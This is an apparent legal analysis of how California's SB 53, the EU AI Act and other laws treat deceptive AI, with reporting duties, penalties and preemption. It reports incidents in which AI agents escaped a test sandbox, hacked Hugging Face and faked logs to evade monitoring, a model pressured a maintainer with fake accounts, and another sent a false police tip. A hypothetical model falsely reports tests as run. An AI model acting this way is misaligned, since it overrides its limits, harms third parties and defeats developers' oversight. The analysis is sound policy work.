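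2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation meant to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm. One injured person is enough for the first and third, but the second requires more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. Stealing the weights of even the most capable model would therefore not create a duty to report under any of them if nobody was injured.

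Earlier drafts of the bill were broader, but it was amended to address opponents' concerns, including by limiting some kinds of incident to events that cause harm (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Some law-firm summaries still quote the earlier wording, so a company should check its duties against the enacted text.

Developers must report the fourth kind of incident even if it injures no one. The exception for evaluations applies only to this kind, and it covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. Other summaries make the law look narrower than this. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the duty as limited to incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and as excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running in July.

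### The fourth kind, phrase by phrase

SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques". A model that openly breaks through a barrier has not deceived anyone, however dangerous its behaviour. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that deception is hard to pin down, especially if it depends on what an AI agent intended or tried to hide. It is more practical to check the developer's records. A model that alters its activity log or reports work it never did has given its developer false information, whatever its reasons.

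This part of the law covers only deception "against the frontier developer", so a model can deceive users, outside testers, the police or another company without triggering it. Deceiving the developer's employees must count, since a company can only be deceived through its people. It is less clear whether fooling monitoring software counts, since that isn't deception in the ordinary sense. But the clause expressly protects "monitoring", and it would achieve little if a model could trick an automated monitor without it counting.

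The model must also use deception "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer. This excludes lies about other things, such as a false claim to have fixed a bug. An attempt appears to be enough, because the clause does not require success. However, "to" implies a purpose, which raises the same difficulty as "purposefully" in the EU's ban on manipulation. Here too, a pattern can be evidence of purpose. If a model makes false reports mostly when the truth would have led engineers to restrict it, the reports probably serve to subvert control.

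The next phrase excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so the laboratory in Case D would have nothing to report even if it were a frontier developer. The exception is sensible, because developers might test less for deception if they had to report every lie they provoked. But these tests produce some of the best evidence of deception, and developers need not report it to the state as an incident. The exception does not cover tests of other abilities, so if a model deceives its developer during a test of its biology or hacking skills, the developer may still have to report the incident.

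Finally, the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This probably excludes most incidents. "Demonstrates" suggests more than a suspicion. The law doesn't specify what the risk must have increased from, so it could require that the deception itself made a catastrophe more likely, or only that it revealed a higher risk than the company had assumed. The second reading fits "demonstrates" better and suits a law meant to inform the government about emerging risks.

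Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. They also object that officials often can't tell whether an incident shows a greater risk, or even involved deception, without the information a report is supposed to provide. This is a serious flaw because a company can more easily maintain that nothing was demonstrated if it barely investigates an incident, whereas a thorough investigation may turn up evidence that it must report.

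### Deadlines and readers

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline, like the 15-day one, applies only to the four kinds of critical safety incident.

The report can be very short. The state's form must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

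Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through the portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A company that an AI agent has attacked could therefore alert the state directly. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. The office or the state attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

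| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | New York's new AI office |
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
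| AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The EU's AI Office |

Arnold and Llerena found that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. New York will therefore receive reports of the same kinds of incident as California, but sooner because its deadline is shorter.

UK, Australian and US federal law impose no general duty to report AI incidents, but other reporting duties can apply to an incident's consequences. For example, if a model exposes personal data in the UK and puts people at risk, the business responsible normally has 72 hours to tell the data-protection regulator. The business would not have this duty if the model had only lied to the business's engineers.

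### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system must malfunction or be involved in an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

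Deception is not on this list, so even a model that deceives its developer for months causes a serious incident only if one of the listed results follows. If a model has caused such harm, an authority does not have to show that it deceived anyone.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they happened. The provider must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. That rule would help preserve evidence of deception. But the article has no practical effect yet, because the high-risk rules do not start until December 2027 at the earliest.

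Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's code of practice for these models sets deadlines for the initial report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for the other kinds of harm. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

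The five-day deadline covers cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention. A company could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the harms the Act lists. But the code explicitly includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, and a separate deadline for them would achieve little if that argument were right. A signatory that waited for proof of further harm would be taking a risk.

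Because the definition includes indirect harm, it can cover deception that SB 53 does not. Suppose a user of the companion chatbot in Case A becomes suicidal and dies after the chatbot lies to them. Article 73 probably would not apply even after 2027, since a companion chatbot is not in itself a high-risk system. But if the chatbot runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and that model plausibly contributed to the death, the model's developer would have to inform the AI Office. SB 53 would cover the death only if it resulted from a loss of control of a frontier model, and that description fits poorly when the chatbot's owner could switch it off at any time.

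The AI Office can still learn of deception that causes no harm through model reports. Signatories must update these reports when they have reason to think that their case for calling a risk acceptable no longer holds. Discovering that a model had been evading its monitors could easily undermine that case.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with the usual safety filters off. The models escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

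METR investigated in August with OpenAI's permission. It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test's scoring worked. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. METR had agreed to look only at events between 26 June and 13 July and not to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

The incident injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, partly because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs are good evidence that some did, and OpenAI was the company relying on those logs. The exception for evaluations is also a weak defense for OpenAI, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

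The deciding issue is therefore catastrophic risk. OpenAI could point out that the damage was limited and that stealing information about a test is far less serious than killing 50 people. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. Hundreds of agents did both at once, and some falsified the records that might have exposed them. On the facts known since August, the argument for a duty to report is at least as strong as the argument against.

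California's officials disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. His statement is weak authority on the fourth kind of incident, because neither he nor the lawmaker who questioned him discussed deception. The lawmaker went on to list thresholds for computing power, money, injuries and property damage. The hearing also took place before METR published its findings. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it does not settle whether this incident was reportable.

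The case for a report is clearer under the EU's code. OpenAI has signed it, and the attack was a cybersecurity breach involving OpenAI's models. If one of those models was already on the EU market, the five-day deadline probably applied. The AI Act's exemption for testing before release could cover only the model OpenAI had not yet released. In any case, the Commission could not have fined OpenAI at the time, because its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August.

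### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July, Britain's AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI described the incident in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and reported that no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack if told that its target was a real person unconnected with the test.

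This is a clearer case of deception than the break-in at Hugging Face, because fake accounts are meant to make someone believe in people who don't exist. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But it is further from being reportable in California. The fourth kind of reportable incident does not apply because the model deceived the maintainer, not Anthropic, and the other three do not apply because nobody was hurt.

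The AI Act probably did not require a report either. An attempted attack that damages nothing does not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, and is hard to classify as a serious breach under the code. British law imposed no duty to report, even though a British government body ran the test.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Philadelphia police

Also in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's handlers marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have had little effect on any investigation. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Also in October, Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company described the impact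 as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

None of the reporting duties applied. The false information went to the police instead of the developer, and it injured nobody. SB 53 may not cover Haiku 4.5, since it is one of Anthropic's smaller models and its training may have used less computing power than the law's threshold. Under the AI Act, a tip that the police discard does not cause serious harm. A duty could have applied if officers had acted on the tip and arrested someone, because a wrongful arrest could seriously harm a person or violate their rights.

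SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. A company that takes two months to notice an incident has therefore not missed the deadline, so a reporting deadline like this would not have prevented the delay in detection.

| Event | Whom the model deceived | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI, if the agents faked logs to avoid its monitoring | Arguable under the fourth kind; the state's view is that it was not | Probably, under the code, for any model already on the EU market |
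| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test | The maintainer of a software project | No | Probably not, because no serious harm resulted |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip | The Philadelphia police | No | No |

### Case C: the safety tests that never ran

Unlike Mythos 5 and Haiku 4.5, the model in Case C deceives its developer, and it does so during ordinary work. The model lies about tests, but nobody designed those tests to see whether it would lie, so the exception for evaluations does not apply.

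The developer's best argument is that the model did not lie "to subvert" anything. It may only have learned that engineers reward reports of finished work. To check this, the developer could compare the tests the model skipped with those it ran. If the model skipped slow tests of every sort, it was probably trying to save time. If it mostly skipped tests that could have led the engineers to restrict it, the false reports look like a way to evade their controls.

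The subject of the tests matters just as much. Lies about tests of whether the software crashed have little bearing on catastrophic risk. But suppose the tests checked whether the model would help make a biological weapon or resist being shut down, and the engineers gave it more freedom because it appeared to pass. The company then no longer has the evidence behind its view of the risk, and it should report within 15 days of discovering the deception. A single false report about a minor test would not qualify as a reportable incident.

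EU law does not require the incident to be reported, even though the engineers are in Dublin. Internal use may bring the model within the AI Act, but a false test report that has harmed nobody is not a serious incident under the Act.

### Reports filed so far

California has not yet published how many reports it has received. At the August hearing, a lawmaker asked Snow whether any had come in through the portal. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the recent incidents, but gave no number. Snow had said earlier that the state knew of these incidents because companies disclosed them voluntarily, and that the office had since briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53.

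The first annual report should give a better picture, though it won't identify companies and may leave out many losses of control. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these events may have been trivial, but under SB 53 even a serious loss of control is reportable only if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe, or involves the kind of deception the law specifies.

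### Proposals to widen the duty

Support for a broader duty has grown since July. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026), the Governor of California announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals have not yet changed the duty.

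State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Wiener may be right, but SB 1047 also required an incident to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument against reporting.

Arnold and Llerena propose a more useful change. They would require companies to report loss of control or deception even without proof of harm, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice first and the details once it had dealt with the incident. Less urgent events could also be combined and anonymised in reports, so that companies would not be worse off for looking carefully for incidents.

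A broad reporting duty could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports, and certainly would if it covered every false statement by a model. A better trigger would be deception that helps a model get around a restriction or affects someone outside the company, with an exception for tests designed to elicit deception. That trigger would have covered all three incidents of July 2026, and officials would not have had to decide whether a false police tip or a set of faked logs increased the risk of a catastrophe.

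## Enforcement, penalties and the conflict between US federal and state law

The company behind a deceptive AI system usually holds most of the evidence, including training records, instructions and conversation logs, so an authority's power to demand that evidence matters about as much as the size of its fines. EU authorities have broad powers to demand it. In the United States, the states are more active than the federal government, which is trying to stop some of their actions.

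### Authorities in the EU

Market surveillance authorities in each EU member state enforce the AI Act's bans and transparency rules. They can demand documents, test a system and order it off the market. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. If one company develops both a model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the office can supervise the product too.

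Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models. If the AI Office can't tell from a provider's documents whether it has complied, it can evaluate the model, including through its source code. The Commission can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the provider only for intentional or negligent breaches, but a provider that never checked its model for deception would have trouble showing that it was careful.

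National authorities and courts enforce the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. They can require a trader to prove a factual claim, and treat the claim as false if the trader can't. In Case B, the retailer would have to produce its stock records.

### Federal and state authorities in the United States

The FTC can demand documents and testimony, but it has limited power to make companies pay. It generally can't seek a fine for a first breach of section 5, although it can seek a little over $53,000 for each breach of an existing order. In *AMG Capital Management v FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of getting refunds for consumers. The FTC can still seek refunds in other ways, for instance when a company breaks a specific FTC rule, and many companies agree to pay when they settle.

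State attorneys general can ask a court for penalties even for a first violation. Florida's suit over ChatGPT has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). States also investigate together. After the break-in at Hugging Face, 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

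Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, so outsiders who spot a violation depend on that office to act. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards promised in the company's own framework. The group couldn't take this claim to court under SB 53. OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

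### Authorities in the United Kingdom and Australia

Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it without going to court. Ofcom has similar powers under the Online Safety Act, but only over the chatbots the Act covers.

The ACCC can compel a company to hand over documents and back up its claims, but it must persuade a court to impose a large penalty. The eSafety Commissioner can direct a service to comply with an industry code and, if the service doesn't, ask a court for a penalty of roughly A$50 million.

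### Whether an injured person can sue

The AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority but gives injured people no right to damages. Approved consumer groups can bring collective actions over breaches that harm consumers. Consumers can also claim compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract under the national laws that implement the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

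A person with a serious injury may do better under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The directive could help a user who becomes ill after months of using the companion in Case A, but only if the company put the product on the market after that date.

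In the United States, only the government can sue under section 5. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs who have lost money or property can win restitution and an injunction but not damages. Families whose relatives died after talking to chatbots have therefore relied on negligence and product liability. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of one such case proceed against Character Technologies, and the company and Google agreed to settle it in January 2026.

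Advocacy groups are testing the limits of private enforcement. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups, seeks an injunction rather than money from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It alleges that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. The groups may rely on a 2023 ruling by California's Supreme Court that an organisation can sue if it has spent resources countering an unlawful practice. Much of their evidence is the companies' own public warnings, which help prove that the companies knew of the danger but make it harder to argue that they hid it.

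British consumers who buy something because of a misleading statement or an aggressive practice can usually undo the purchase within 90 days, or claim a discount or damages. In Australia, any person or business that loses money because of misleading conduct can sue for damages.

### Maximum penalties for one large company

The AI Act caps fines for banned practices at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, the cap is €15 million or 3 per cent, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the caps would be €1.4 billion and €600 million.

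| Rule | Ceiling | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | Higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover | €1.4 billion |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover | €600 million |
| AI Act, Article 50 (disclosure and marking) | Higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover | €600 million |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, coordinated cross-border cases | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | At least €200 million, if it earns €5 billion there |
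| UK consumer law | Higher of £300,000 and 10% of worldwide turnover | €2 billion |
| UK Online Safety Act | Higher of £18 million and 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue | Up to €2 billion |
| Australian Consumer Law, section 29 | Highest of a fixed sum (A$50 million under a 2022 reform), three times the benefit or, if a court can't determine the benefit, 30% of Australian turnover during the breach | €300 million on the last measure, if it earns €1 billion there during the breach |
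| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new violation | About $1.8 million for a year |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | $250 million for 100,000 violations |

These are maximums, and the penalty in an ordinary case will be far lower. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, which covers the bans and Article 50, the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two figures. If the company in Case A is a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, its maximum for a banned practice is €700,000.

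For this company, the maximum fine is higher for a consumer offence in Britain than for a banned AI practice in the EU. The false stock claim in Case B doesn't cause enough harm to fall under the EU's ban, but it does break a British law that allows a fine of up to 10 per cent of turnover.

SB 53's fines are so small that California would have to prove hundreds of separate violations to reach the EU's ceiling for general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is still far below that ceiling. A company of this size is more likely to obey these laws to avoid bad publicity, or because a violation could support a larger case under another law, than to avoid the fines themselves.

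California's Unfair Competition Law can lead to much higher penalties because a court may count a separate violation for each misleading message or each person who received one. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If a chatbot repeats one falsehood in a million conversations, prosecutors could allege as many as a million violations.

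### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face in September 2026. He then served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

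The state brings two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, meaning interference with rights shared by the public. The complaint's caption does not list SB 53 as a separate claim, but a breach of SB 53 could still count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. California's Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. That failure might breach SB 53 if those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework.

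The older laws probably suit this case better. SB 53's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and has a good-faith defence. California would also have struggled to argue that OpenAI failed to report the break-in, because the state's own Office of Emergency Services had said the incident fell below SB 53's threshold.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Xinhua reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators.

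The evidence includes deception by the models themselves. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the allegation that the models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". But a model doesn't break either law by fooling its developer's monitors. The state's deception claim depends on what OpenAI told people about its safeguards.

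The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and cooperated with Bonta's office. The complaint disputes that OpenAI cooperated, alleging that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

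The fact that other companies have the same problem is a weak defence to the deception claim, because a company can still mislead people about how well it manages a common problem. The defence may work better against the nuisance claim. California's courts have accepted broad nuisance claims, notably against companies that promoted lead paint while knowing it was dangerous. But those companies sold a product that stayed in people's homes, and OpenAI can argue that a short attack during testing is too different.

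### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list them and withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. It also directed the FTC to explain when a state law that requires changes to a model's "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deception.

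An executive order cannot by itself displace a state statute, but Congress can, and so can an agency using powers Congress has given it. The order therefore pushed agencies to find such powers. The Federal Communications Commission had already suggested in September 2025 that it might use its own authority to preempt state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

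*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that six months after the order, states were still passing laws, but narrower ones on subjects such as children's use of chatbots, while Congress had stalled.

### The argument that state laws compel deception

The administration's main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. If a hiring model gives one group of applicants lower scores, such a law may require the developer to adjust the model. The administration argues that the adjusted scores are less truthful, that customers expect the most accurate answer, and that a developer who adjusts the scores without telling customers deceives them. If so, the state law requires what section 5 forbids, and federal law prevails.

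On 1 July 2026 the FTC put this theory into a proposed policy statement. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal names the Colorado law even though the state had already repealed it.

The argument fails at several steps. If a model learned to score job applicants from biased past decisions, correcting the bias may make its predictions more accurate. Also, under the FTC's theory, the alleged deception lies in the lack of disclosure, so a developer that adjusts its model and discloses the change can obey both laws. Courts usually find this kind of conflict only when a company can't comply with both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted.

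Critics also object on free-speech grounds. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller argues that the Supreme Court has protected both video games and the way platforms select content, and that the FTC did not identify any deceived consumers. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) urge the agency to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the government is not allowed to decide what is true. This objection is strongest when the FTC treats a developer's editorial choices as fraud, and much weaker when a company makes a specific false claim about its product.

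Even if the FTC's theory were right, it would hardly affect the California laws discussed here. SB 53, SB 243 and SB 942 mostly require companies to disclose more. Adam's Law restricts what a chatbot may tell a child, but stopping it from claiming to be human doesn't make it less truthful.

### The Justice Department's cases

The Justice Department has supported challenges brought by others. In April 2026 it joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument doesn't depend on section 5. Colorado replaced the law the following month.

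In August the US Department of Justice backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on tools that digitally undress people in photographs, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its view without becoming a party to the case.

Companies can also challenge state laws without federal help. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued over AB 2013, California's training-data law, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. A company that stops complying because it expects a state law to be invalidated therefore takes a considerable risk.

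### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle most of this dispute but has not agreed on how. In June 2026 the White House and members of Congress discussed limiting state AI laws in return for federal child-safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). The bipartisan draft, which would preempt state laws for three years, is one possible model. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

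The wording of a federal bill would determine which state laws it displaces. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, but leave general consumer law and child protection in place. Such a bill would most threaten SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and would also rule out proposals such as Tennessee's bill to criminalise certain kinds of training. California's rules on children's chatbots would probably survive. It is less clear whether SB 942 would, because it requires companies to build marking into their systems but also helps consumers recognise AI-made content.

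General consumer law would stay in force, so California could still sue over the lies in Cases A and B. Its suit against OpenAI would be more open to challenge. The state relies on general laws but wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models, and OpenAI could argue that this amounts to regulating AI development. The state could more easily defend its claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards than its demand for safer testing.

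## Why training a model to deceive is mostly lawful

A company that deliberately trains a model to lie, and does nothing else with it, usually breaks no law in any of the five legal systems. None of them expressly permits such training, but each law applies only when there is something more than training, such as a product on the market, a consumer or a false public statement.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Consumer law in the US, UK and Australia |
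|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No rule on what a model may learn | No banned training objective | Does not apply |
| Internal use | May apply, if the company puts a system into service in the EU | Large frontier developers must follow their own frameworks; all must report some deception | Does not apply |
| Trials on real users | The research exclusion does not cover them | Large developers must follow their frameworks | Applies if the trial is part of the company's trade |
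| Release | Bans, transparency rules and duties on general-purpose models | Transparency report | Applies to the company's claims and its product's |
| Use by a customer | Bans also bind the deployer | No duties for the customer | Applies to the business that uses the model on consumers |

### Two exclusions in the AI Act

The bans in Article 5 apply only from release or use, so training a model would not breach them even if the Act had no exception for research. Two exclusions in Article 2 confirm this.

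Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption applies equally to universities and to companies building commercial products.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models, including their outputs, that are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exemption can still apply once a system is in use, but it ends if the system also serves another purpose.

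In paragraphs 30 to 33 of its guidelines on the bans, the European Commission applies these exclusions to manipulation. Developers have "the freedom to experiment" with functions that might count as manipulative in a consumer product. Researchers may also study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli from an AI. The Commission reasons that early experiments help developers make their systems safe before selling them.

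The laboratory in Case D can probably rely on both exclusions. Article 2(8) is safer for a company that also sells models, because the company can easily show that it hasn't released the model but might struggle to prove that science was its only purpose. Article 2(6) becomes more useful if the laboratory shares the model with other researchers. A business that later built a product on that model could not rely on Article 2(6).

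Under paragraph 33, excluded research should still follow recognised ethical and professional standards, and it must comply with other EU law. For example, if the company in Case A trains its companion on users' private conversations, it needs a legal basis under data-protection law. But it would also need one to train the companion to be honest, because the requirement concerns the use of personal data.

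### Where the exclusions end

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means temporarily trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The Commission gives the example of a town that wants to test facial recognition on volunteers in the street during carnival. The town must follow the Act's rules for such systems unless it uses a supervised "sandbox" or the Act's procedure for real-world tests. In July 2026 the European Union opened that procedure to more high-risk systems, but specified that it applies "without prejudice to the prohibitions under Article 5", so testers still may not use a system to manipulate people in ways that Article 5 prohibits.

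If the company in Case A gave an unfinished companion to 5,000 people in Portugal to find out which version kept them talking longest, the research exclusion wouldn't cover the trial. The ban on harmful manipulation could then apply if serious harm were likely. The exclusion would cover training the same companion on simulated users. But rewarding a model for engagement usually requires data from real users, so the exclusion may not cover some of the training most likely to produce learned deception.

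The exclusion also covers only development work. Once a company releases a model, the Act applies to it, including whatever it learned in training, and the training records can help prove that a deceptive technique had a manipulative objective.

A company that updates a live chatbot every week trains most versions after the first release. Article 2(8) may not exempt that later training, because it covers only work done before a system reaches the market. This makes little practical difference to the bans, because they still apply only when the company supplies or uses the new version.

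The remaining limit is that a provider could lose the exclusion by using the model itself, since this arguably counts as putting a system into service. The exclusion probably covers studying a model, such as when engineers in Dublin check whether it lies, but not using it for work, such as writing the company's software. In Case C, the engineers do both with the same model, and the Act has no rule for that.

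### General-purpose model duties that reach back into development

Some duties on providers of general-purpose models seem to contradict Article 2(8), because a provider has to act during development to meet them. For example, it has to keep the training records needed for Article 53, and run many of the evaluations needed for Article 55, before release. Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will reach the computing threshold for systemic risk, and it may know this before training ends.

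Training a model to deceive mostly does not conflict with Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act, because they apply only once a company places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company becomes the provider of such a model only by placing it on the EU market. The company must have certain records and evaluations on the day of release, so it has to start collecting them earlier.

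A company that trains a large model to mislead people, keeps no records and deletes the model a month later has not breached either article. If it instead releases the model in the EU, it is in breach from the first day because it can't produce the documentation.

Article 52 is harder to reconcile with the exclusion because the two-week notice period can end before a model is released. The best reading is that Article 52 is a specific rule for companies that plan to release a model in the EU and overrides the general exclusion. In any case, the company only tells the Commission that its model is large enough to need supervision.

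The code of practice for these models goes further, since signatories promise in Measure 4.2 to stop developing a model if they find its risks unacceptable. But a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act. A signatory that broke this promise and then abandoned the model would probably face no penalty. If it released the model, it could no longer rely on the code to show that it had complied with the Act.

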